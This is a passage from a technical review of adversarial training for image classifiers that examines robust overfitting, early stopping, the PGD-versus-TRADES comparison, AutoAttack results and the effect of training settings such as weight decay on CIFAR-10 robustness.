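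Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They raised τ by one at each of two epochs and tried three pairs of epochs. For every row in the table, they report results from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD-10 | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
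| Stopped early, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Stopped early, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Stopped early, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.7% | 52.9% | 46.0% |

Stopping the attack early raises clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowers robust accuracy by less than one point under PGD-10 but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so a PGD-10 score alone would miss more than half of this loss. The trade may still suit someone who values clean accuracy. Of the three pairs of epochs, the one with the highest PGD-10 score does not have the highest AutoAttack score, though those differences are small enough to be noise.

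### Selection in papers from 2026

Some recent papers choose checkpoints on validation data. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) mislabelled a few training images to probe for weak points in robust networks. They kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images. They did not use their measures of weakness to choose it, so the choice could not directly favour the effect they were looking for. They do not explain how they formed the CIFAR-10 validation set.

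The ImageNet checkpoint was chosen by PGD-20 accuracy on validation data. Researchers commonly report final ImageNet results on the official validation set, so unless a paper describes a further split, the same images may have been used for both selection and reporting.

Yan and colleagues, who also chose their checkpoints on validation images, warn that this may bias the selection. Their results suggest that the choice did not depend on the test scores. For a large Wide ResNet trained with Muon, the "best" checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 46.58%, slightly lower than the last checkpoint's 46.76%. If "best" meant the highest test score under the same attack, the last checkpoint would have been chosen.

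Other papers don't make clear which images were used to choose the checkpoint. In 2020, Pang and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy without specifying the images. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also defines the "best" epoch as the one with the highest robustness against PGD-10, and there is no sign of a separate validation set in its CIFAR-10 results. For the paper's own method, the best checkpoint scores 60.44% under PGD-10 and the last one 59.70%. The older methods MART, GAT and FGSM-SDI also score slightly higher at the best epoch, and for several others the best epoch has the same scores as the last. Choosing on test images would produce this pattern, but choosing on validation images could too.

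How the checkpoint was chosen matters little in the paper by Zhao and colleagues. They trained for 110 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, so training ended before robust accuracy had much time to fall. Their method's two checkpoints differ by 0.74 points, which limits how much the choice of epoch could have added to its PGD-10 score. Under PGD-50, the method leads TDAT, an earlier single-step method, by 3.9 points, which is too much for selection bias of this size to explain.

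## The 2020 comparison with TRADES and other methods

Rice and colleagues compared early-stopped PGD training with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet and an L-infinity limit of about 8/255. Under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to evaluate TRADES, the early-stopped baseline had 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. TRADES was the only method Rice and colleagues trained themselves among those whose gains early stopping was supposed to match.

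### The head-to-head figures

Rice and colleagues quoted the published TRADES score and also retrained TRADES with its public code. They tested both methods with the PGD-10 attack from their own experiments. The table gives results for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Network | Attack | Images used to choose the checkpoint | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, early-stopped | TRADES's 20-step PGD | Test set | 57.7% |
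| TRADES, published result | TRADES's 20-step PGD | Test set, according to Rice and colleagues | 56.6% |
| TRADES, re-run | TRADES's 20-step PGD | Test set | 55.9% |
| Plain PGD training, early-stopped | Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 | Test set | 56.8% |
| TRADES, re-run | Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 | Test set | 55.0% |

Rice and colleagues attribute the 55.0% to "the TRADES model", which could mean the network that Zhang and colleagues released. It more likely means the re-run, because Rice and colleagues' full results list 55.0% as the re-run's peak. The drop from 55.9% to 55.0% also matches the 0.9 points that the baseline loses under the stronger attack. If so, plain PGD training leads the re-run by 1.8 points under either attack and the published TRADES result by 1.1 points.

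Ten steps do more damage than twenty here, probably because the steps are larger. Zhang and colleagues used twenty steps of 0.003 and a limit of 0.031 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The allowed range for each value is therefore 0.062 wide, but twenty steps cover only 0.060, so a value that starts at one end cannot quite reach the other even if every step goes the same way. Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 in a range 16/255 wide, which a value can cross in eight steps. Their limit is also very slightly larger.

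In the paper's introduction, Rice and colleagues describe the baseline's 56.8% and TRADES's 56.6% as results against the same attack, but the baseline's figure comes from PGD-10 and TRADES's from the weaker 20-step attack. This error shrinks their method's lead from 1.1 points to 0.2.

The lead of 1.1 points is 110 of the 10,000 test images. If the two networks disagreed on 20% of the images, sampling error alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.45 points. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the spread of 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues found across ten runs of a similar network would add roughly 0.3 points of uncertainty to the difference. The combined standard error is nearly 0.6 points, about half the lead. Choosing the baseline's checkpoint on test images may also have added a few tenths of a point to the lead. The result is therefore good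 evidence that plain PGD training can match the published TRADES score, but weak evidence that it can beat it.

TRADES also had no advantage in clean accuracy at the same robustness, although it was designed to manage the trade-off between the two. The baseline's best checkpoint had a clean accuracy of 86.1%, against 84.1% for the re-run of TRADES and 84.92% for the published network.

The baseline's 1.8-point lead over the TRADES re-run under PGD-10 comes entirely from its lower natural error, the error on unaltered images. Boundary error was practically the same, at 29.3% for the baseline and 29.1% for TRADES. The TRADES penalty is meant to reduce boundary error, but it did not reduce it meaningfully further than plain PGD training did at its own peak.

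A rougher comparison is possible on a smaller network, ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues measured 50.64% robust accuracy with TRADES at β = 5, the most robust setting they tried on that network. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped pre-activation ResNet-18 peaked at 53.3% under the stronger PGD-10 attack. The gap of 2.7 points is weak evidence about the loss functions, because the networks differ slightly in design and the two teams used different training settings, but it does suggest that the Wide ResNet result was not a fluke.

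### TRADES already stopped early

The published score for TRADES also depended on early stopping. The main text of the TRADES paper lists 100 training epochs, and Rice and colleagues describe a schedule that cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. The public code follows the same schedule but ends at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. Pang and colleagues, who compared the settings of about twenty adversarial training methods, credit the TRADES code with the first use of early stopping.

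Most of the jump in robust accuracy comes within one epoch of lowering the learning rate. A training log in *robust overfitting*, the code release for Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), shows this for plain PGD training on a ResNet-18 with the first learning-rate cut after 60 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test images was 47.2% just before the cut and 51.7% one epoch later. It peaked at 52.6% in the fifth epoch after the cut and had fallen to 48.1% by the end of the run, 45 epochs later. Stopping one epoch after the cut would have captured 4.5 of the 5.4 points gained by the peak and avoided the decline.

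The stopping point was even better placed for TRADES itself. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100-epoch schedule, the checkpoint at epoch 76, just after the first learning-rate cut, had the highest robust accuracy of the run. They write that TRADES relied on picking the best checkpoint by its test score, though a fixed stopping epoch does not by itself show which images were used to choose it.

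Rice and colleagues then trained TRADES for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, they changed nothing else in the TRADES code. Robust accuracy fell to 49.4% by the end. They compare this figure with a peak of 55.9% in one place and 55.0% in another, but those peaks come from different attacks. The fall is therefore either 6.5 or 5.6 points, depending on which attack produced the 49.4%. With plain PGD training, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points over the same schedule, so TRADES also overfits, though it seems to do so somewhat less.

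Rice and colleagues tried all four combinations of two networks and two schedules. Robust accuracy clearly declined in every combination except the pre-activation ResNet-18 on TRADES's own 100-epoch schedule. They suggest that this schedule is short enough to act as early stopping, and that a smaller network has less capacity to overfit. The 200-epoch schedule also gave a slightly better best checkpoint, so the longer run did not hurt TRADES's peak performance.

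TRADES's original lead of 9.6 points therefore came from comparing a network near its peak with one that was probably well past it. When Rice and colleagues compared both methods at their peaks, plain PGD training led by 1.8 points under PGD-10. At the end of training, TRADES led by 0.8 points, 49.4% to 48.6%, but that lead practically disappears if the 49.4% came from the weaker attack. The ranking depends on the stage of training, but the gap is far smaller than 9.6 points when both methods are compared at the same stage.

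Early stopping accounts for only part of the baseline's rise from 47.0% to 57.7%. Pang and colleagues point out that the PGD networks of Rice and colleagues were more robust than the original released network even without early stopping. The baseline ended training at 48.6% under PGD-10. Adding the 0.9-point difference between PGD-10 and the 20-step attack gives about 49.5% under the 20-step attack, which is 2.5 points above the released network. By this rough estimate, about 8.2 of the 10.7 points came from keeping an earlier checkpoint and about 2.5 from other differences between the two training runs, such as weight decay.

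### Did both sides use the same network?

A deeper or wider network is usually more robust, so the comparison needs the same architecture on both sides. Rice and colleagues write that both sides used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10. They kept this description in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020.

This depth is wrong for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues report using a Wide ResNet of depth 34 and width 10, both in their paper and on their code page, and Pang and colleagues also list TRADES at depth 34. If the baseline really had 28 layers, the two methods used different architectures.

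The released code suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the paper misstates the network's depth. The CIFAR-10 training script in *robust overfitting* creates a Wide ResNet with a depth of 34 and a default width factor of 10. The scripts for CIFAR-100 and SVHN use the same depth. The width can be changed from the command line, as it was in the experiments on network size, but the depth cannot. Unless Rice and colleagues edited the script before releasing it, the network described as 28 layers deep had 34.

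The main result holds whether the baseline network had 34 layers, which would match the TRADES architecture as intended, or 28. Matching TRADES with the smaller network would be more impressive. The discrepancy matters more for reproducing the 56.8%, because anyone who builds the network from the paper's description will train a different one.

### How far the claim about "virtually all" gains follows

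Rice and colleagues write that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all" recent improvements on PGD training. They cite four papers as examples, on logit pairing, feature denoising, ME-Net and TRADES. They report no runs with the first three, and the training logs they released contain none. TRADES is the only competing method whose published robust accuracy they quote.

A reasonable argument supports the wider claim. If early-stopped PGD training equals the score of TRADES, and TRADES had the highest score on a benchmark, then early-stopped PGD training also equals or beats every other method on that benchmark. This comparison doesn't require retraining the other methods, provided that their scores come from the same data, perturbation limit and attack.

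The comparison table in the TRADES paper supports this argument for CIFAR-10. Apart from TRADES and the five defences with masked gradients, Zhang and colleagues list four methods that they tested with the 20-step attack under the usual limit, in addition to plain PGD training:

- A method that adds the loss on attacked images to the ordinary loss kept 45.89% robust accuracy.
- A method from work on provable robustness kept 23.54%, and its clean accuracy was only 27.07%.
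- A method that trains the network to give stable predictions under random noise kept 0.15%.
- A method that penalises the gradient of the loss kept 0%.

All four were already below the released PGD network's 47.04%. TRADES was the only method in that table that improved on plain PGD training, so matching TRADES removed every gain in the table. Another team's results support this. When it tested many released defences with AutoAttack in the spring of 2020, the early-stopped PGD network ranked first among those trained without extra data.

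The argument is harder to apply to the other three methods that Rice and colleagues name. Take logit pairing. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, minimises a loss with three parts:

α · L(f(x′), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x), y) + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ / λ

Here x′ is the attacked image, and α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between attacked and clean images. The last term penalises the distance between the network's outputs on the two versions of an image. A smaller λ makes this penalty stronger. Unlike TRADES, logit pairing uses an attack that raises the ordinary loss on the true label.

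*Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, by Mosbach and colleagues, is a strange example for Rice and colleagues to cite for logit pairing. If a method's high score comes from gradient masking, there is little real gain for early stopping to match. Only a stronger attack, not a different checkpoint for the baseline, could show whether the gain is real.

Feature denoising is meant to clean up a network's internal representation of an image. Pang and colleagues say its network was trained on ImageNet, in batches of 4,096 images, and had the best robustness reported up to then. A CIFAR-10 ranking cannot show whether early-stopped PGD training would match it, and neither can the ImageNet experiments of Rice and colleagues, who did not compare either of their two networks with feature denoising or any other rival method.

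ME-Net builds on matrix estimation, which recovers a full grid of numbers from noisy or incomplete entries. As with the other two, Rice and colleagues do not report a score for it alongside their own, so their only support for the claim about ME-Net is a citation.

Even if early-stopped PGD training matches such a method's published score, the method may still add something. Suppose plain PGD training has 48% robust accuracy at its last checkpoint and 56% at its peak, while a rival has 54% at its last checkpoint. Early stopping alone more than makes up the rival's published lead of six points. But if the rival also overfits and peaked at 60%, it would still be four points ahead when both stop early. Ruling this out requires training the rival and tracking its robust accuracy over the whole run. Rice and colleagues did this for TRADES and found that its published score already included the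 benefit of early stopping, but they did not do it for the other three methods.

The evidence against TRADES is also narrower than the general wording suggests, because it concerns the L-infinity limit. Rice and colleagues trained TRADES once under an L2 limit of 128/255, with a pre-activation ResNet-18. Its best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 46.4%, against 71.6% for plain PGD training, and its clean accuracy then fell from 84.3% to 66.1% by the end of the run. The 25-point gap in robust accuracy is more likely due to bad settings than to a weakness in TRADES. The TRADES code came with no L2 settings or L2 attack for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues used the attack settings that had worked for plain PGD training. They present the run as an example of robust overfitting and do not count it as a win for the baseline, which seems right.

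In the notes to their code, under the heading "No algorithmic improvements over PGD-based adversarial training", Rice and colleagues write that early stopping can provide "all of the algorithmic gains" over PGD. In the paper they write the more careful "virtually all" and allow for one exception, training with extra unlabelled data. Their experiments establish the claim for TRADES on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, and the benchmark ranking extends it to weaker methods tested in the same way. For feature denoising and ME-Net, the claim was a plausible guess, given how far robustness falls after its peak in plain PGD training.

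## What a stronger attack showed about the baseline and its rivals

Rice and colleagues compared the early-stopped baseline with TRADES under PGD attacks, so their results don't show whether either method would remain robust under a stronger attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used AutoAttack to test more than 50 networks from 35 papers, including the baseline and TRADES. The baseline still matched TRADES, while several methods with higher published scores were less robust than the 2017 PGD network.

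### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD has two weaknesses that AutoAttack is meant to fix. One is its fixed step size, which someone has to choose and which suits some networks better than others. APGD (Auto-PGD) instead starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. In a 100-step attack, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, at ever shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has not risen since that check and the step size was not cut then. After each cut, it resumes from the altered image that has produced the highest loss.

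The other weakness is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When p is almost exactly 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A network can reach this state without being robust. Suppose its three highest logits are 10, 7 and 4, with the correct class first, and the rest are negligible. Then p is about 95%. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but p now differs from 1 by only about e⁻³⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic can't represent.

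Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, DLR is −3/6 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, because the factor of 100 cancels. DLR becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit.

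AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps.
- Targeted APGD uses a version of the DLR loss that pushes the image towards one particular wrong class. It takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the decision boundary into a given wrong class, again for nine classes.
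- Square Attack, the random search, makes up to 5,000 queries to the network per image and uses only its output scores.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly to begin with and all four attacks fail. The combined score is therefore never higher than the lowest of the four, and it is often lower because the attacks succeed on different images. One network trained with bilateral adversarial training had 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% robust accuracy under the four attacks, in the order listed, but only 29.4% under all four combined.

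Using different kinds of attack also protects against the complete failure of any one of them. The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are of little use. FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, but Square Attack cut the network's accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

### Why the attack has fixed settings

Before AutoAttack, each team usually tested its own method with attack settings it chose itself. Croce and Hein show how much these settings can matter by running 100-step PGD with several step sizes. With steps of a tenth of the perturbation limit, a method called feature scattering had 67.4% robust accuracy and the early-stopped baseline had 56.9%. Changing only the step size, to twice the limit, removed this lead of more than ten points, leaving feature scattering at 57.3% and the baseline at 57.6%.

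AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so its scores don't depend on anyone's skill or effort in tuning the attack. In tests of 49 networks without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The exception was local linearisation, whose original paper had already used a far more compute-intensive attack with 180 random restarts.

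A fixed attack can still miss weaknesses specific to one defence, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. When they gave Square Attack more queries and restarts against k-winners-take-all, robust accuracy fell from 20.4% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. For adversarially trained networks, the remaining error seems small. The later attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lowered an early-stopped CIFAR-100 network's score by only 0.05 points and a pre-trained rival's by 0.11.

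Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that has since grown to more than 120 models. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, so that new methods do not merely adapt to AutoAttack. RobustBench remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

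### The CIFAR-10 results

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results under the L-infinity limit of 8/255, or 0.031 for TRADES. In the first group, Carmon and colleagues and Alayrac and colleagues trained on additional unlabelled images, and Hendrycks and colleagues started from a network they had pre-trained on other data. YOPO, in the second group, is mainly a way to speed up adversarial training. ME-Net, in the third, is the matrix-estimation method that Rice and colleagues named among those whose gains early stopping could match.

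| Group | Method | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data | Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.5% | 3.0 |
| Extra data | Alayrac and colleagues | 56.3% | 56.0% | 0.3 |
| Extra data | Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4% | 54.9% | 2.5 |
| No extra data, score held up | Early-stopped baseline | 58% | 53.4% | 4.6 |
| No extra data, score held up | TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 3.4 |
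| No extra data, score held up | Local linearisation | 52.8% | 52.8% | 0.0 |
| No extra data, score held up | YOPO | 48.0% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
| No extra data, score held up | PGD network of 2017 | 47.0% | 44.0% | 3.0 |
| Score collapsed | Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
| Score collapsed | Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% | 32.3 |
| Score collapsed | ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |

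Croce and Hein got most of the networks from the researchers who developed them, but retrained YOPO using its public code. Their published figure for TRADES is 0.2 points lower than the TRADES paper's, which doesn't change the ranking.

Extra data gave a real advantage, as Rice and colleagues had already conceded. Carmon and colleagues' network was considerably smaller than the baseline but six points more robust, so network size can't explain its lead.

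None of the networks trained without extra data beat the baseline. Its lead over TRADES was 0.34 points, or 34 of the 10,000 test images, which is within sampling error. Local linearisation was 0.6 points behind, which is also close to a tie. YOPO and the 2017 network were clearly less robust.

Some of the highest published scores belonged to methods whose accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. Ten of the networks that Croce and Hein tested had published scores above the 2017 network's 47.0% but were less robust than it under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation had the highest published score, six points above the best method that used extra data.

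### Two ways a claimed gain can vanish

A method's published gain over the 2017 network can vanish because that network was a poor example of PGD training, or because the attack overestimated the new method's robustness. The AutoAttack results make it possible to separate the two. Let R be the new method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, B that of the 2017 network and B* that of the early-stopped baseline. Let O_R and O_B be the amounts by which the published scores of the new method and the 2017 network exceed their AutoAttack scores. Then:

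published gain = (R − B*) + (B* − B) + (O_R − O_B)

The first term is the method's gain over a better baseline, the second is the old baseline's shortfall, and the third is the part of the gain that came from a weaker attack on the new method.

| Method | Published gain over the 2017 network | Gain over the early-stopped baseline | Shortfall of the 2017 network | Effect of a weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
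| TRADES | 9.39 | −0.34 | 9.38 | 0.35 |
| Local linearisation | 5.77 | −0.58 | 9.38 | −3.03 |
| Feature scattering | 13.56 | −16.78 | 9.38 | 20.96 |
| ME-Net | 5.76 | −27.12 | 9.38 | 23.50 |

TRADES showed a large gain almost entirely because the old baseline was weak. AutoAttack confirms that the TRADES network was nine points more robust than the 2017 network, so improving only the attack would have left TRADES looking like a large advance. The gain disappeared only when Rice and colleagues trained a better PGD network.

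Feature scattering, by contrast, was 7.4 points less robust than even the 2017 network under AutoAttack, so no better baseline was needed to refute its claimed gain. Early stopping could not have exposed the problem, because the most robust network that Rice and colleagues trained without extra data reached 58.2% under PGD-10, below the 60.6% published for feature scattering and far below the 68.7% for adversarial interpolation. Their claim that early stopping matches "virtually all" gains holds for these methods only because a stronger attack eliminated the gains.

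A PGD comparison would have correctly ranked ME-Net below the early-stopped baseline, but for the wrong reason. ME-Net's published score of 52.8% was lower than the baseline's, so early stopping would have seemed to account for its gain. AutoAttack, however, cut that score by 26.5 points, to about half. Because ME-Net has a random component, Croce and Hein adapted the test by averaging 20 gradient calculations at each step, and they used only the two APGD attacks on 1,000 images. The standard error is about 1.4 points, much smaller than the drop.

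Network size and training settings also differed, so early stopping may not explain all of the 2017 network's 9.38-point shortfall. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) isolates the effect better by comparing checkpoints from the same PGD training run on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint was 7.7 points more robust than the final one under PGD-10 (52.6% against 44.9%) and 5.9 points more robust under AutoAttack (47.7% against 41.8%). On SVHN, the advantage was 7.5 points under PGD-10 and 8.4 under AutoAttack. Early stopping therefore does improve robustness, though PGD-10 somewhat overstated the gain on CIFAR-10.

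*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that MART had higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training under a 20-step PGD attack, 58.6% against 56.1%, but was 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack. Both methods were at their best checkpoints, so MART's lead was due only to the weaker attack.

A weak attack can make even TRADES look more robust than it is on another data set, SVHN. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that the best TRADES checkpoint was five points ahead of plain PGD training under PGD-10, but more than six points behind under AutoAttack.

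The problem continued after 2020. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) compares several methods on the same ResNet-18, averaging over three seeds. GAIR-AT, which weights some training images more than others, had 64.9% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, more than 11 points above plain PGD training. Under AutoAttack it had 41.4%, about eight points below plain PGD training.

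### What counts against the baseline

The early-stopped baseline lost more accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES did. Its published score of 58% is the rounded PGD-10 result for the widest network that Rice and colleagues trained. APGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced the score only to 57.0%, but targeted APGD reduced it to 53.4%, and the other attacks barely lowered it further. Pushing images towards particular wrong classes was therefore much more effective than running a longer attack on the usual loss.

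This difference affects the comparison with TRADES. Under cross-entropy APGD, the baseline led by 1.7 points, about the same as its lead over the TRADES re-run in the 2020 comparison. Under targeted APGD, the lead shrank to 0.3 points. Similarly, in the 2022 ResNet-18 results, plain PGD training was 0.8 points ahead of TRADES under 20-step PGD but 0.3 points behind under AutoAttack. Attacks that only raise the ordinary loss seem to favour plain PGD training slightly, so the small win that Rice and colleagues reported was partly due to the attack they used.

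Network size also favoured the baseline. Rice and colleagues released weights for Wide ResNets of width 10 and width 20, and Croce and Hein tested the wider one, while the TRADES network had width 10. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer has twice as many inputs and outputs. The ranking of these two networks therefore can't show which training method is better at equal size.

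*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports 52.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain PGD training on a network the same size as the TRADES one. That puts PGD training half a point behind TRADES instead of a third of a point ahead. Both gaps are too small to show which method is better.

The baseline was less impressive under the L2 limit, where Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks. The baseline's score fell from 71.6% to 67.7%, while the other four lost between 0.1 and 1.2 points. It came third, behind two ResNet-50 networks with 72.9% and 69.2%. But the baseline was a smaller pre-activation ResNet-18, and it still beat two Wide ResNets trained with other methods.

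The worst result was on CIFAR-100, where the baseline's robust accuracy fell from a published 28.1% to 19.0%, while the pre-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues had 28.4%. That network was larger and used extra data, so its lead is not surprising. The baseline's nine-point drop is harder to explain, because it is twice as large as the drop on CIFAR-10.

The most likely explanation is that Croce and Hein received the wrong checkpoint. In the notes to their code, Rice and colleagues describe the released CIFAR-100 weights as the best checkpoint. But the network Croce and Hein tested had 53.8% clean accuracy and only about 20.5% robust accuracy under ordinary 100-step PGD. Rice and colleagues' paper reported 52.7% and 28.1% for the best checkpoint, and 54.1% and 21.4% at the end of training, which is a much closer match. A longer PGD attack alone is unlikely to explain a drop of almost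 eight points from the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, since it lowered the CIFAR-10 baseline's by less than two.

Retrained networks support this explanation. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain PGD training of a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, at the smallest of its four perturbation limits. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports 24.3% at 8/255. If the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues was similar, AutoAttack would have lowered its accuracy by about four points, and robust overfitting in the released weights would account for the other five. The baseline would still have been more than four points behind the pre-trained network.

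## What remained of the gap when training settings were equalised

Early stopping can't be the only reason plain PGD training caught up with TRADES. The TRADES code also stopped early, and the PGD networks that Rice and colleagues trained were more robust than the released 2017 network even at the end of training. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that something else differed between the experiments, and they went through the code to find it.

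Three training settings differed between the two codebases. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code used 0.0002. They started each training attack from a random point anywhere in the allowed range, while the TRADES code started from Gaussian noise around the image. The two codebases also ran batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, in different modes during the attack. None of these settings is part of the loss function, which was supposed to be the difference between the methods. Once both methods had the same settings, TRADES was ahead again, but by one or two points instead of nine.

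### Settings across 21 methods

Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 adversarial training methods, partly from the papers and partly from the code.

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Length of training | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 images |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 (four methods), 0.0002 (nine), 0.0005 (eight) |
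| Early stopping of training | Two methods: TRADES and the baseline of Rice and colleagues |

The value 0.0002 probably spread from the 2017 PGD code, because 0.0005 is the more common choice in the rest of deep learning.

A ranking of released networks compares combinations of loss function, schedule, batch size and weight decay. The AutoAttack ranking by Croce and Hein standardised the attack but could not standardise the training. A network trained with a good loss function and a poor weight decay would rank too low, and readers would blame the loss function.

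### Weight decay

Weight decay discourages a network from fitting its training images with large, finely balanced weights. A weight decay of 0.0005 pulls weights towards zero two and a half times as strongly as one of 0.0002, but few readers of a paper would check for this difference.

Pang and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets with plain PGD training, changing only the weight decay and the width. Training lasted 110 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105. Each row gives the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, so every network benefited from early stopping.

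| Width | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

At width 10, going from the lowest to the highest value raised robust accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 points under AutoAttack. Most of the improvements researchers had published since 2017 were smaller.

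Clean accuracy hardly changed, with a spread of 0.3 points at width 10. Training without attacks was just as insensitive to the weight decay. A researcher who chose the weight decay by clean accuracy, or carried it over from ordinary image classification, would not have noticed that it mattered.

Rice and colleagues had also studied weight decay as a possible remedy for robust overfitting, but they varied it by factors of ten from 0.0005 up to 5. The lowest value they tried was already the best of the three in common use, so their search could show that more weight decay did not help, but not how much worse a competing method did by using less.

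The low scores at lower weight decay may be partly due to the learning-rate schedule. With a lower weight decay, a network learns faster at first but also begins to overfit sooner, so a learning-rate cut at epoch 100 may come too late. Pang and colleagues tested this by moving the cuts to epochs 40 and 45 for the two lower values, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network with a decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower, so the late cut does not explain all of the difference in the table.

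Their explanation for the rest of the gap is geometric. They plotted slices through the space of images around a few test images and marked where the network classified correctly. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the correct region around each image was larger, so an attack had to change the image more to cause an error. The plots illustrate this effect but don't explain why it arises.

### Batch normalisation and batch size

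A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. In train mode, it computes both from the current batch and uses them to update running averages. In eval mode, which is used when the network is deployed, it uses the running averages instead. Adversarial training requires choosing which mode to use while PGD is altering the images.

Rice and colleagues ran the attack in train mode, as the 2017 code did, so every attack step updated the batch-normalisation running averages. With PGD-10, ten of the eleven forward passes that update these averages use images the attack has not finished altering. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode, which the TRADES code uses, because it keeps those images out of the averages.

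Switching batch normalisation from train to eval mode had a negligible effect on robustness. Across six network architectures, it changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points, but it raised clean accuracy in all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The batch normalisation mode therefore can't explain why the baseline caught up in robustness, though it can distort comparisons of clean accuracy. It gave TRADES a small advantage in clean accuracy that was unrelated to its loss, yet TRADES still had lower clean accuracy than the baseline in 2020.

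Batch size can matter as much as weight decay if the learning rate stays the same. On the Wide ResNet of width 10, PGD-10 accuracy was 56.6% with batches of 128 images, 52.9% with 256 and 50.2% with 512. When Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the last two figures rose to 56.1% and 55.5%. Doubling the batch size alone, to make better use of hardware, can reduce robustness by more than a new loss function is likely to increase it.

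The choice of optimiser can reduce robustness similarly. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, another widely used rule for updating weights, lowered AutoAttack accuracy on the same network from 52.2% to 46.5%. Gradually raising the learning rate over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### A breakdown of the 9.4 points

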